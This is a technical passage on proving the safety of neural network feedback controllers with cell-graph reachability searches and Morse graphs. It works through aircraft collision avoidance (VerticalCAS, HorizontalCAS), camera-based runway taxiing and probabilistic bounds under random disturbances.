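queue ← all unsafe nodes
while queue is not empty:
    remove a node c from queue
    for each node p with an edge to c:
        if p is not in marked:
            add p to marked and to queue
return all nodes that are not in marked
```

This search needs a list of predecessors for each node, which we can build in one pass over the edges. It also needs the edges of every cell, including cells that the system never visits.

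The unmarked nodes, which we call W, form the largest closed safe set of cells. W contains no unsafe node, because the search marks all of those at the start. No edge leaves W, because a node with an edge to a marked node would itself be marked. To see that W is the largest such set, let S be any closed safe set and suppose the search marks some of its nodes. Let c be the first node of S that it marks. S contains no unsafe node, so the search must have marked c because of an edge to a node c′ marked earlier. But S is closed, so c′ is also in S, which contradicts the choice of c. The search therefore marks nothing in S, so S lies inside W.

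Katz and colleagues write the same calculation as a recursion. Let F(c) = 1 for every unsafe cell, and for every other cell let F(c) be the largest value of F among its successors. Starting from a cell with F(c) = 0 is certainly safe, while F(c) = 1 is inconclusive. When the graph has cycles, the recursion can have several solutions. For example, for a safe cell whose only edge leads back to itself, the recursion reduces to F(c) = F(c), which both 0 and 1 satisfy. We get the right solution by setting F to 0 on all safe cells and then applying the recursion until nothing changes.

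### Why the two searches agree

The forward search returns "safe" exactly when every initial node is in W. If it returns "safe", the reached nodes, which include the initial nodes, form a closed safe set, so they all lie in W. Conversely, if every initial node is in W, the search never finds an unsafe node, because no edge leads out of W.

The backward search also gives a verdict for every possible starting cell, so if the initial set changes, we only need to look up the new initial cells. After an inconclusive forward search, we would have to search from each of the other initial cells separately to learn which are safe. A successful forward search, however, gives the smallest closed set that contains the initial cells, which describes where the system can go more tightly than the backward search does.

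### Verdicts for the one-dimensional example

In the earlier example, the plant was x′ = 1.5x + u, the controller computed u = −x, and the safe set ran from −4 to 4. With cells of width 4, the backward search marks every cell, so the result is inconclusive for every initial set. With cells of width 2, it marks none, which proves the loop safe from every state between −4 and 4.

To get different verdicts for different cells, we can weaken the controller so that its output stays between −1 and 1:

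u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1).

This network still computes −x when x is between −1 and 1, but outputs −1 for larger x and 1 for smaller x. We use eight cells of width 1, numbered from left to right. No neuron changes sign inside a cell, so linear bounds give the exact range of control inputs. As before, we bound the plant separately.

| Cell | Next states | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 = [−4, −3) | [−5, −3.5) | 1, outside |
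| 2 = [−3, −2) | [−3.5, −2) | 1, 2 |
| 3 = [−2, −1) | [−2, −0.5) | 3, 4 |
| 4 = [−1, 0) | (−1.5, 1) | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 = [0, 1) | (−1, 1.5) | 4, 5, 6 |
| 6 = [1, 2) | [0.5, 2) | 5, 6 |
| 7 = [2, 3) | [2, 3.5) | 7, 8 |
| 8 = [3, 4] | [3.5, 5] | 8, outside |

The backward search marks the outside node, then cells 1 and 8, then cells 2 and 7, and stops. Cells 3 to 6 remain unmarked, so the loop is safe when it starts in any state from −2 up to but not including 2.

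This is almost exactly right. When x is above 1, the real loop is x′ = 1.5x − 1, which multiplies the distance from 2 by 1.5 each period. A system that starts at 2.1 leaves the safe set after eight periods. One that starts at exactly 2 stays there forever, but its verdict is inconclusive because it shares cell 7 with states that escape.

A forward search from the interval between −0.5 and 0.5 starts in cells 4 and 5, adds cells 3 and 6, and returns "safe". If we extend the initial set to 2.9, the search finds a path from cell 7 through cell 8 to the outside node. Here, the abstract counterexample matches a real trajectory, 2.9 → 3.35 → 4.025.

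### The cells reachable at exactly step t

Some published algorithms compute the set Rₜ of cells reachable at exactly step t, instead of accumulating all the cells reached so far. R₀ contains the initial cells, and Rₜ₊₁ contains the successors of all cells in Rₜ. The algorithm in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* stops when Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁, provided no set so far contains an unsafe cell.

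The accumulated set can grow at most K times on a graph with K cells, so it must reach a fixed point. Rₜ may never reach one, because it can lose cells as well as gain them. For example, if a controller overshoots so that every state in cell A moves to cell B and every state in B moves back to A, then starting from A, Rₜ alternates between {A} and {B}, while the accumulated set is {A, B} from the first step onwards.

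*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* recommends checking Rₜ for repeating cycles if it does not settle, since otherwise no inductive argument covers all future time. Rₜ settled in all the collision-avoidance experiments.

Each set determines the next, so if Rₜ equals an earlier set Rₛ, the sets from Rₛ to Rₜ₋₁ recur in the same order forever. If none of the sets up to that point contains an unsafe cell, no later set does either, so the repeat proves safety.

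We can stop computing sets before one repeats exactly if Rₜ is contained in Rₜ₋₁. Removing cells from a set cannot add successors, so Rₜ₊₁ is contained in Rₜ, Rₜ₊₂ in Rₜ₊₁, and so on, and every later set lies inside Rₜ₋₁. More generally, we can stop once Rₜ lies inside the union of all the earlier sets, which is the stopping test of Bacci and colleagues. The accumulating search stops under the same condition.

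Since there are only 2^K sets of cells, Rₜ must eventually repeat, but this can take much longer than it takes the accumulated set to stop growing. For example, a graph made of six separate cycles with 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 cells has only 41 cells. With one initial cell in each cycle, the accumulated set contains all 41 cells after 12 steps, but the sets Rₜ first repeat after 30,030 steps, the least common multiple of the six lengths.

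Rₜ is still useful because it can shrink. The accumulated set always includes the initial cells, so it cannot show that the system moves away from them. Katz and colleagues used Rₜ to show that a taxiing aircraft ends up near the centre of the runway.

A backward search can give a wrong proof of safety if each step replaces the set of marked nodes instead of adding to it. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use the same pseudocode for both search directions, and it replaces the set, although their text describes appending cells. Suppose b is the only unsafe node, its only incoming edge comes from a cell c, and c has no incoming edges. The search replaces {b} with {c}, then {c} with the empty set, which then stays the same. Read literally, this result means that no cell can reach b, although c can. The problem disappears if every unsafe node has an edge to itself, because marked nodes then stay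 marked.

### Where trajectories can settle

The graph also restricts where a trajectory can be in the long run. A trajectory is infinite and the graph is finite, so the matching path in the graph must visit some nodes repeatedly.

Two nodes belong to the same strongly connected component if a path leads from each to the other. Contracting every component to a single node gives the condensation graph, which has no cycles except self-loops (edges from a node to itself). A component is *recurrent* if it contains at least one edge, so a component with a single cell is recurrent if that cell has a self-loop. The Morse graph keeps only the recurrent components and shows which of them can lead to which others.

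Finding the components takes linear time. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow, 2025) mentions two algorithms for this, Tarjan's and the Kosaraju–Sharir algorithm. The Kosaraju–Sharir algorithm runs a depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it can before backing up, and lists the nodes in the order the search finishes with them. It then takes nodes from the end of the list and searches backwards from each, ignoring nodes that already have a component. Each backward search finds exactly one component.

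In the eight-cell example, cells 3 to 6 form one recurrent component, and cells 1, 2, 7 and 8 are each recurrent on their own. The Morse graph has a path from 7 to 8 to the outside node, another from 2 to 1 to the outside node, and no edge out of the component of cells 3 to 6. For this analysis, the outside node must not have edges to all the cells, because it would then form one component with cells 1, 2, 7 and 8, and the graph would no longer show the direction in which the system moves.

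Kalies, Mischaikow and Vandervorst (2026), in *A Homological Approach to Dynamics*, give an example in which trajectories can settle in two places. They divide the interval from −2 to 2 into five equal cells. The two outer cells and the middle cell have self-loops, and the remaining edges lead outwards from the middle on each side. A trajectory that leaves the middle cell must therefore end up in one of the outer cells. This holds for every function whose transitions follow the same edges, even if its trajectories move erratically within a cell.

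Recurrent components can also prove that the system reaches a region. A cell outside all recurrent components lies on no cycle, so a path can visit it at most once. So every path enters a recurrent component after finitely many steps. If a cell can reach only one such component M, every trajectory from that cell enters M and never leaves. *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to find *regions of attraction*, the sets of starting states from which a controller brings a system to a given place. If M and every cell on the way to it are safe, the same argument also proves safety.

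The components depend on the grid. Kalies and colleagues analysed a two-variable model of a fish population with 2²³ rectangles, about 8.4 million. Over a small range of the model's parameters, every trajectory could end up in a single lowest component. Fixing the parameters tightened the bounds on the next states, and with the same number of rectangles the analysis found two separate places where trajectories could settle. With 2²⁵ rectangles, another component split in two.

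A recurrent component shows only that a trajectory might stay in it. To prove that one does, Kalies and colleagues compute an algebraic quantity called the Conley index. If the index is nontrivial, the component contains a set of states that the system never leaves, but a trivial index is inconclusive.

### Experiments with robot controllers

Vieira and colleagues tested Morse graphs on three simulated systems: a pendulum, a car that cannot reverse, and the Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the links. Some controllers were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and others were linear-quadratic regulators (LQRs), a classical design based on a linear approximation near the goal. The car also had a hand-designed steering law named after Peter Corke, and the Acrobot had a hybrid controller, in which a neural network brings the system near the goal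 and an LQR then takes over.

For comparison, they used a Lyapunov neural network, which learns a function whose level sets outline the region of attraction. They estimated the true region by simulating each system from a fine grid of starting states. The table gives the percentage of that region each method found.

| System | State variables | Controller | Cells | Morse graph | Lyapunov network |
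|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | LQR | 65,536 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Pendulum | 2 | Learned | 65,536 | 98.5% | 30.2% |
| Car | 3 | LQR | 1,048,576 | 0% | 7.6% |
| Car | 3 | Corke | 1,048,576 | 86.7% | 10.2% |
| Car | 3 | Learned | 1,048,576 | 100% | 91.5% |
| Acrobot | 4 | LQR | 1,048,576 | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| Acrobot | 4 | Hybrid | 1,048,576 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

The zero for the car with an LQR comes from a grid that was too coarse. The method merged 74 per cent of the state space into one recurrent component, so it could not locate the goal region. The learned car controller had a milder form of this problem. On a coarse grid, its recurrent component was ring-shaped, because a car that arrives facing the wrong way drives a loop to correct its heading. A finer grid distinguished these long loops from endless circling and gave a smaller component around the goal. Some long Acrobot trajectories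 also appeared recurrent.

The time each edge covers has a similar effect. If it is very short, hardly any states leave their cells, and the whole state space can become one recurrent component.

With the Corke controller, some trajectories left the grid. Vieira and colleagues added a node for the space outside the grid, with no outgoing edges, and removed from the region of attraction every cell that could reach this node. They also used the Morse graph to improve the controller. They gave a second Corke controller a goal inside the first one's region of attraction and used the second controller for all states outside that region. The combination reached the original goal from the entire state space.

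The Morse graph needed 6.6 million simulation steps for the pendulum with an LQR, compared with 667 million for the Lyapunov network. But it needed more steps than the Lyapunov network for the hybrid Acrobot controller and for the car with an LQR.

These results are not safety proofs because they rely on an estimated Lipschitz constant. Vieira and colleagues simulated the system from the corners of each cell and used the constant to enlarge the simulation results. The graph is sound if the constant is a true upper bound, but if the estimate is too low, the graph may lack edges that the real system follows.

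### Graphs from learned models of the dynamics

Simulating from every corner of every cell takes a lot of computation, and with a physical robot it may be impossible. In *Data-Efficient Characterization of the Global Dynamics of Robot Controllers with Confidence Guarantees*, Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) instead trained a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates its own uncertainty. For each cell, they took the smallest box around the predicted next states of its corners. They added a second box around the prediction for its centre, large enough to contain the true next state with a chosen probability. They then drew an edge from the cell to every cell that either box overlapped.

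This needed far less data. For the learned car controller, 10,000 simulation steps were enough to find the whole region of attraction, compared with 520 million for the earlier method. But for the pendulum with an LQR, it found 91 per cent of the region, down from 97 per cent.

The method also made dangerous errors, wrongly assigning up to 2 per cent of the pendulum's state space, and up to 22 per cent of a simulated lunar lander's, to the region of attraction. The pendulum errors occurred with 300 training trajectories and a confidence level of only 12.5 per cent. After 900 more samples, the team could raise the confidence level to 95 per cent, and the errors disappeared. More data did not eliminate the errors for the lander, whose behaviour does not fit the assumptions of the Gaussian process.

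Even at a confidence level of 95 per cent, we would expect about 3,300 cell centres on a grid of 65,536 cells to have a true next state outside their confidence box, because the level applies to each centre separately. Some of these states may still fall in the box around the predicted corners, but a single missing edge that the system follows invalidates the safety proof.

In *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems*, Rivas, Kalies and colleagues (2025) studied systems that switch between different laws of motion. They learned the laws and the boundaries between them from 50 trajectories, then built a graph on 128 × 128 cells. They judged the results against reference graphs computed from the true equations. Neither of their two test systems had a neural controller.

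One system was a genetic switch, in which two genes suppress each other until one dominates. The reference graph had nine recurrent components. The learned switching model also gave nine, but a Gaussian process gave 19 because it assumes smooth motion, and the switch's law of motion changes abruptly. The other system was an oscillator that settles into a repeating cycle. The reference graph and the switching model's graph both had four components, the Gaussian process's had two, and the Lipschitz method's had one. The Lipschitz method used a single constant for the whole region, which was so large that the graph did not separate the unstable point at the centre from the cycle around it.

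A graph can match the reference well and still lack an edge. The usual remedy is to widen each cell's set of next states by a bound on the model's error. Rivas and colleagues prove that this also works for their learned models if the bound is small enough. Gameiro and colleagues prove a related result for neural networks that model the dynamics. If a piecewise-linear network is accurate enough, its Morse graph shows how the true system settles, at the chosen level of detail. Their theorem does not give the required accuracy, and they see no way to derive a sharp general bound from finite data.

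The systems in these experiments have at most four state variables. For larger systems, *V-MORALS* (2026) and *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) compute Morse graphs in a learned space with fewer dimensions.

### Self-loops and proofs that the system leaves a cell

In the one-dimensional example with cells of width 2, the cell A = [−4, −2) has a self-loop because its over-approximated next states run from −4 to 1. The real feedback loop moves every state in A to between −2 and −1, so the self-loop is spurious.

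Deleting a self-loop from any cell A does not change the safety verdict of either the forward or the backward search. In the forward search, following the loop leads only back to A, which the search has already reached. The backward search can use the loop to mark A only if A is already marked.

A proof that the system leaves A is different, because it must rule out every path that stays in A forever. The spurious self-loop creates such a path, A, A, A, …, and so blocks the proof, even though the real system leaves A after one period. Likewise, a spurious cycle through several cells blocks a proof that the system leaves those cells. This matters whenever we want to show that a system reaches a goal as well as avoiding danger.

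A self-loop can also represent real transitions even though no trajectory stays in the cell. One example comes from a family of functions used by Gameiro and colleagues. It maps x to 0 below 0.5, to 2x − 1 between 0.5 and 0.995, and to 0.99 above 0.995. The cell from 0.9 to 1.1 has a self-loop because 0.99 maps to 0.98, which is in the same cell. The trajectory then continues through 0.96 and 0.92 to 0.84, which is outside the cell. Every trajectory that starts in the cell leaves within five steps.

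*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) recommends deleting a self-loop only with a certificate that the system leaves the cell, and lists unjustified deletion as a typical mistake in building such graphs. In its running example, a vehicle must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The vehicle travels 2.5 units per control period, and each cell covers 5 by 4 units of position and 36 degrees of heading.

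For this vehicle, we can find a certificate by hand. While the vehicle is in one cell, its heading stays within 18 degrees of the middle of the cell's heading range, so it advances at least 2.5 · cos 18° ≈ 2.38 units per period in the direction of that middle heading. The cell's diagonal is about 6.4 units, so the vehicle must leave the cell within three periods.

After we delete a self-loop that represents real transitions, some steps of the system no longer have a matching edge in the graph. A path now lists the cells in the order the trajectory visits them, without immediate repeats. We can still use the graph to prove that the system always avoids some cells or eventually reaches others, but the number of edges in a path no longer equals the number of control periods that have passed.

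Each edge can also cover several steps, which gives the system more time to leave its cell. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a graph of this kind for proving that a spacecraft reaches its docking region. None of the paper's reachability methods, including this one, succeeded on the docking problem.

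## Aircraft collision avoidance and runway taxiing: what was proved

The best-documented proofs that use cell graphs concern aircraft. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University applied the method to two collision avoidance systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. In 2021, a team that included Kochenderfer applied it to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images.

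VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS imitate early versions of ACAS X, a family of systems that give pilots advisories on how to avoid other aircraft. ACAS X chooses advisories using a large table that holds a score for each one in every situation. Certified aircraft computers have little memory, so engineers have proposed replacing the table with neural networks. For VerticalCAS, nine networks reduced the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes. Their advisories differ from the table's about 5 per cent of the time, so evidence that the table is safe doesn't show that the networks are safe.

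*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes both systems as proof-of-concept implementations of ACAS X. Airliners do not carry these systems, but certification researchers still often use them as test cases, for example in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS must prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The proof assumes that the intruder flies level. Let h be the intruder's relative altitude, v the aircraft's own climb rate, and τ the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Once a second, the system issues an advisory and the pilot responds with a vertical acceleration a. In feet and seconds, the equations are

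h′ = h − v − a/2

v′ = v + a

τ′ = max(0, τ − 1).

The acceleration drops to zero once the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate.

On the grid of 653,600 cells, the search starts from every cell with τ = 40 and moves forward one second at a time. When τ reaches zero, every reachable cell is at least 390 feet above or below the aircraft.

The proof has to continue past this point because the intruder may be flying in the same direction at the same speed. The two aircraft would then stay close horizontally, and only their difference in altitude would keep them apart. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* therefore continued the search with τ held at zero. The reachable set stopped changing after another 29 seconds, with a separation of at least 530 feet, which proves safety for unlimited time.

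This first result sets the margin δ on the pilot's acceleration to zero. The pilot then accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared after an ordinary advisory, and at 13.4 after a strengthened one. When the system reports no conflict, the pilot may choose any acceleration up to 3 in either direction. To find out how much these assumptions matter, Julian and Kochenderfer increased δ step by step:

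| δ (ft/s²) | Least separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Least separation after convergence (ft) | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 | Yes |
| 1 | 375 | 530 | Yes |
| 2 | 215 | 510 | Yes |
| 3 | 200 | 510 | Yes |
| 4 | 113 | 420 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | 420 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | – | No |

If the system instructs a pilot in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot may take 3.5 seconds to reach that rate at δ = 5, compared with about 2 seconds at δ = 0. The proof succeeds at δ = 5 with a margin of one foot, but the result is inconclusive at δ = 6.

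For pilots following an ordinary advisory, the acceleration range at δ = 5 is wider than the one the table's designers assumed. When there is no conflict, it is narrower, since the designers allowed accelerations of up to 10.7 feet per second squared and the proof allows only 8.

The proof also assumes that the countdown τ falls by exactly one each second, so it doesn't cover an intruder that turns towards the aircraft and arrives early.

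### Pilots who respond late

The results so far assume that the pilot responds immediately. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a delay of up to three seconds, the proof failed, even with δ = 0.

The failure comes from repeated reversals. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the system advises the pilot to descend. The pilot is still following an earlier advisory and climbs above the intruder. Climbing is now the better way to gain separation, so the system reverses its advice. But the pilot has just begun to follow the advice to descend, and the aircraft drops back towards the intruder's altitude. This can repeat until the two aircraft nearly collide.

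The repair is a rule outside the networks that allows the system to reverse its advice only once. If the networks would reverse it a second time, the system keeps the previous advisory. To include this rule in the graph, each node must record the number of reversals as well as the recent advisories. With this rule, the search found no reachable near mid-air collision. The safety result therefore applies only to the networks combined with the rule.

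Julian and Kochenderfer first found this problem and its repair in an earlier version of VerticalCAS. For that version, the verifier Reluplex took 175 processor hours to run 32.8 million queries. ReluVal later took about a fiftieth of the time per query, even on the slightly larger newer networks.

### A later analysis with counterexamples

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, analysed a larger set of VerticalCAS networks, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons instead of five layers of 25. Their method, which doesn't use a grid, starts from an existing proof that a pilot who always chooses from certain permitted manoeuvres can never have a near mid-air collision. They then checked whether each network's advice always stays within those manoeuvres. If it does, the proof also applies to the network, for unlimited time.

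Of the eight networks checked for intruders in level flight, only those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then reverses to a strengthened descent. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later, although it was still avoidable when the system reversed.

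These results don't contradict the 2019 proof. Teuber and colleagues used different networks and required good advice in every state from which the aircraft could still avoid a collision. The 2019 search considered only states that an aircraft can reach if it has followed VerticalCAS since the encounter began, so bad advice in any other state didn't count as a failure. Teuber and colleagues' stricter test is useful if a pilot might ignore the system for a while and then start to follow it.

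### HorizontalCAS

HorizontalCAS advises the pilot to turn weakly or strongly to either side, or reports no conflict. Its state contains the intruder's position along two axes and its heading, both relative to the aircraft. Here τ is the time until vertical separation is lost, counting down from 80 seconds. There are 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ. When τ falls between two of those values, the system rounds it down.

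The grid has 74.1 million cells. Checking five advisories in each cell for all 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor hours. The search converged 115 seconds after τ reached zero and proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, about twice the 500-foot limit.

The assumptions are much stricter than for VerticalCAS. The aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Weak turns are exactly 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns exactly 3.5. The aircraft flies straight when there is no conflict, and the intruder always flies straight. When Julian and Kochenderfer let each turn rate vary by a small amount δ, which also allowed the intruder to turn slightly, the search soon reached a near mid-air collision.

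Retraining the networks with a lower penalty for issuing alerts made the system warn pilots sooner and more often. The proof succeeded for the retrained networks with δ = 0.2 degrees per second. This margin is still small, because the model used to create the table let the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second.

The same search can show how long the system may safely ignore an intruder, which matters when a second intruder is more urgent. Julian and Kochenderfer checked whether intruders that started outside a circle around the aircraft were safe. The proof failed when the circle reached 2,000 feet behind the aircraft and 10,000 feet ahead, but succeeded when they extended the circle to 11,600 feet ahead.

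### Equal speeds and sensor errors

The method can't prove HorizontalCAS safe if both aircraft fly at the same speed. Suppose an intruder is directly behind the aircraft and on the same heading. The true distance between them stays constant, but any excess in the bounds on the next states makes those bounds extend into the neighbouring cell. The graph therefore has a path on which the intruder moves closer, cell by cell, until it reaches the aircraft. If the aircraft is 15 feet per second faster than the intruder, the true distance grows by 15 feet in each step, which can cancel an excess of up to 15 feet.

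Smaller cells might solve this problem, but they wouldn't help against an intruder that is faster than the aircraft and at least as agile. The graph allows every possible manoeuvre, including deliberately chasing the aircraft, and such an intruder might really catch it.

The proof fails with a 5 per cent sensor error for the same reason it fails with the delayed pilot. Many cells allow strong turns in both directions regardless of the previous advisory, so the graph contains paths on which the system keeps reversing its advice until the aircraft nearly collide. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalising reversals more heavily during training or limiting them with a rule, but report no proof for a repaired version.

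### Taxiing by camera

The taxiing controller keeps a Cessna 208B near the centre of a runway. A camera on the right wing takes an image, and a neural network estimates from it the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A simple formula then turns these estimates, p̂ and θ̂, into a steering angle φ:

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

The speed v is 5 metres per second, and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres. In the steering formula, p̂ is in metres and the angles are in degrees. An aircraft parallel to the centreline and 1 metre from it therefore steers 0.74 degrees back towards it.

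Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with the generator network described earlier and bounded the steering angle on each of 128 × 128 cells. Because sine and tangent both increase over the relevant range, the smallest next position comes from the smallest p and θ, and the smallest next heading comes from the smallest θ and φ. Likewise, the largest next values come from the largest values of the same variables.

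We can now work out the successors of one cell. If the grid covers positions from −11 to 11 metres and headings from −30 to 30 degrees, the range of the training images, each cell is about 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. Take the cell with p from 2.06 to 2.23 metres and θ from 2.81 to 3.28 degrees, and suppose the verifier finds steering angles between −3.5 and −2.5 degrees. The controller acts once a second, according to ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, so let Δt = 1. The next position is then between

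2.06 + 5 sin 2.81° ≈ 2.31 and 2.23 + 5 sin 3.28° ≈ 2.52 metres.

Since (v/L)Δt = 1, the heading changes by tan φ radians, which for small angles is almost the same as φ. The next heading is therefore between

2.81 − 3.50 = −0.69 and 3.28 − 2.50 = 0.78 degrees.

This box overlaps two intervals of position and four of heading, so the cell has eight successors. Even if the network's estimates were perfect, the steering angle would range from −3.10 to −2.76 degrees, and the cell would still have six successors.

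A single one-second step simplifies the motion, because the aircraft's heading changes during that second. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the benchmark as moving the aircraft in 0.05-second steps and holding the steering angle constant for one second.

### What the taxiing proof found

The edges of the runway are 10 metres from the centreline. For most starting states within these edges with a small heading error, the backward search proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway. It was inconclusive for aircraft that start near an edge and point outwards.

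At least some of these inconclusive cells contain real failures. For example, an aircraft 9.5 metres from the centre and pointing 20 degrees outwards leaves the runway within a second, even if the network estimates its position and heading exactly.

Katz and colleagues also searched forwards from all states within the runway edges and with a heading error of at most 10 degrees. The set of cells reachable at exactly step t shrank to a small region near the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. This proves that the aircraft reaches that region and stays there. It doesn't prove that the aircraft stays on the runway on the way, since in some starting states it is at the edge and pointing outwards. We need the backward search to tell from which starting states the aircraft never leaves the runway.

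The region is larger than necessary. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed the same system with tighter bounds and found that the 2021 method's final set was 175 per cent larger than theirs.

### Images that the generator cannot produce

The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, all taken along one 200-metre stretch of runway. They cropped each image and reduced it to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They left other weather and times of day for future work, so the proof does not cover the controller's behaviour at dusk or in rain.

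The generator may also fail to reproduce some of the images it was trained on. To measure this gap, Katz and colleagues took each training image oᵢ, with its state sᵢ, and found the most similar image that the generator G can produce for that state:

dᵢ = the minimum of ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖ over all latent values z.

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, with each pixel as one coordinate. Changing a single pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, although in practice the difference is usually spread over the whole image. Recall at distance r is the fraction of training images with dᵢ ≤ r. The minimisation has the same form as the search for the largest steering angle, so a neural network verifier can solve it.

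Recall was useful for comparing generators. Katz and colleagues trained a large convolutional generator, then tried two ways of producing a smaller network that the verifier could handle. One trained the small network to copy the large generator's images, and the other trained it to fool another network that judged whether images were real. The generator trained the second way missed whole sections of the dashed centreline and had clearly lower recall. A proof based on it would have ignored many of the images the aircraft sees while taxiing.

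Even with high recall, the proof may not hold for images the generator can't produce, because two images can be close in pixels and still lead the controller to different estimates. One remedy would be to prove safety for every image within distance r of a generated one. The recall at r would then be the fraction of training images that the proof covers. But the training images are only a sample, and they came from a simulator.

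Newer generators reproduce the runway more accurately. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett trained one with 231,000 parameters, about as many as the 2021 generator, and tested both on images kept out of training. The average pixel error was 0.032 for the new generator and 0.041 for the 2021 one. They did not repeat the taxiing proof with the new generator, and they note that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera either. Cai and colleagues write that safety with the generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world".

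### Disturbances without a hard bound

All of these proofs assume that every disturbance is bounded. But engineers often model wind or sensor noise with a Gaussian distribution, which gives deviations of any size some probability. A cell graph would then need an edge from every cell to every other cell, including the unsafe ones, so it could not be used to prove safety.

A bound can also be too wide to be useful. For example, a pilot might occasionally accelerate in the wrong direction. If the graph allows this at every step, it includes a pilot who always does the opposite of what the system advises, and no advice can keep that aircraft safe.

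The solution is to put probabilities on the edges and compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe cell. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) did this for VerticalCAS. In its model, each advisory leads to one of a few accelerations. After advice to climb, for example, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, or downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pilot always responds to the previous advisory, which represents a one-second delay. The intruder accelerates up at g/8, accelerates down at g/8 or keeps its vertical speed, each with probability 1/3.

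Let P(c) be the bound for cell c. It is 1 for unsafe cells. For every other cell,

P(c) = max over a in U_c of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)).

Here U_c is the set of advisories the networks can issue in c, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Cᵢ contains all the cells the aircraft might enter under advisory a and outcome i. The formula uses the worst advisory in the cell and, for each outcome, the worst cell the aircraft could enter. Suppose an advisory has outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells for them have bounds 0.01, 0 and 0.1. The bound for that advisory is then 0.5 · 0.01 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.025.

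The computer starts with P = 0 for all safe cells and applies the formula until the values converge. If we replace every positive probability with "possible", this becomes the backward search.

The assumption about the worst cell makes the bound very sensitive to cell size. In a smaller test, with the intruder always descending at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1, which is useless. The bound fell to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells, 0.0305 with 8.9 million, and 0.0268, the best result, with 12 million.

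For the full problem, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0605 for any encounter that begins 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The computation took about 10 days on nine processor cores. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast, with the intruder about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. For several starting states, the bound was close to the frequency of near collisions in 1,000 simulations, so over-approximation accounts for only part of the bound. Much of the risk comes from the deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot.

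Early on, the analysis also revealed an error in the bounds used to create the networks, which Katz and colleagues say would otherwise have been easy to miss.

### Probability bounds for Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise doesn't have a short list of outcomes, so each edge needs its own bound on its probability. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot with linear dynamics that a ReLU network steers around obstacles. For each pair of cells c and c′, a solver checks whether any state in c can move to c′ with probability at least q. If the solver proves that no state can, q is an upper bound for the edge. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values for q makes the bound as tight as desired.

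Let Q(c, c′) be this edge bound and let Pₖ(c) be the bound on the probability of being in an unsafe state after k steps. Then

Pₖ₊₁(c) = Σ Q(c, c′) · Pₖ(c′), summed over all successors c′ of c.

This is valid but often loose, because the edge bounds can add up to more than 1. Different states in c may be the most likely to move to different successors. For example, suppose a cell has three successors with edge bounds 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the successors' own bounds are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The formula gives 0.4 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.86, although no successor has a bound above 0.5.

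Since the true probabilities add up to 1, we can instead assign probability to the most dangerous successors first and stop when the total reaches 1. In the example, the first successor gets 0.8 and the second gets the remaining 0.2, so the bound is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.48.

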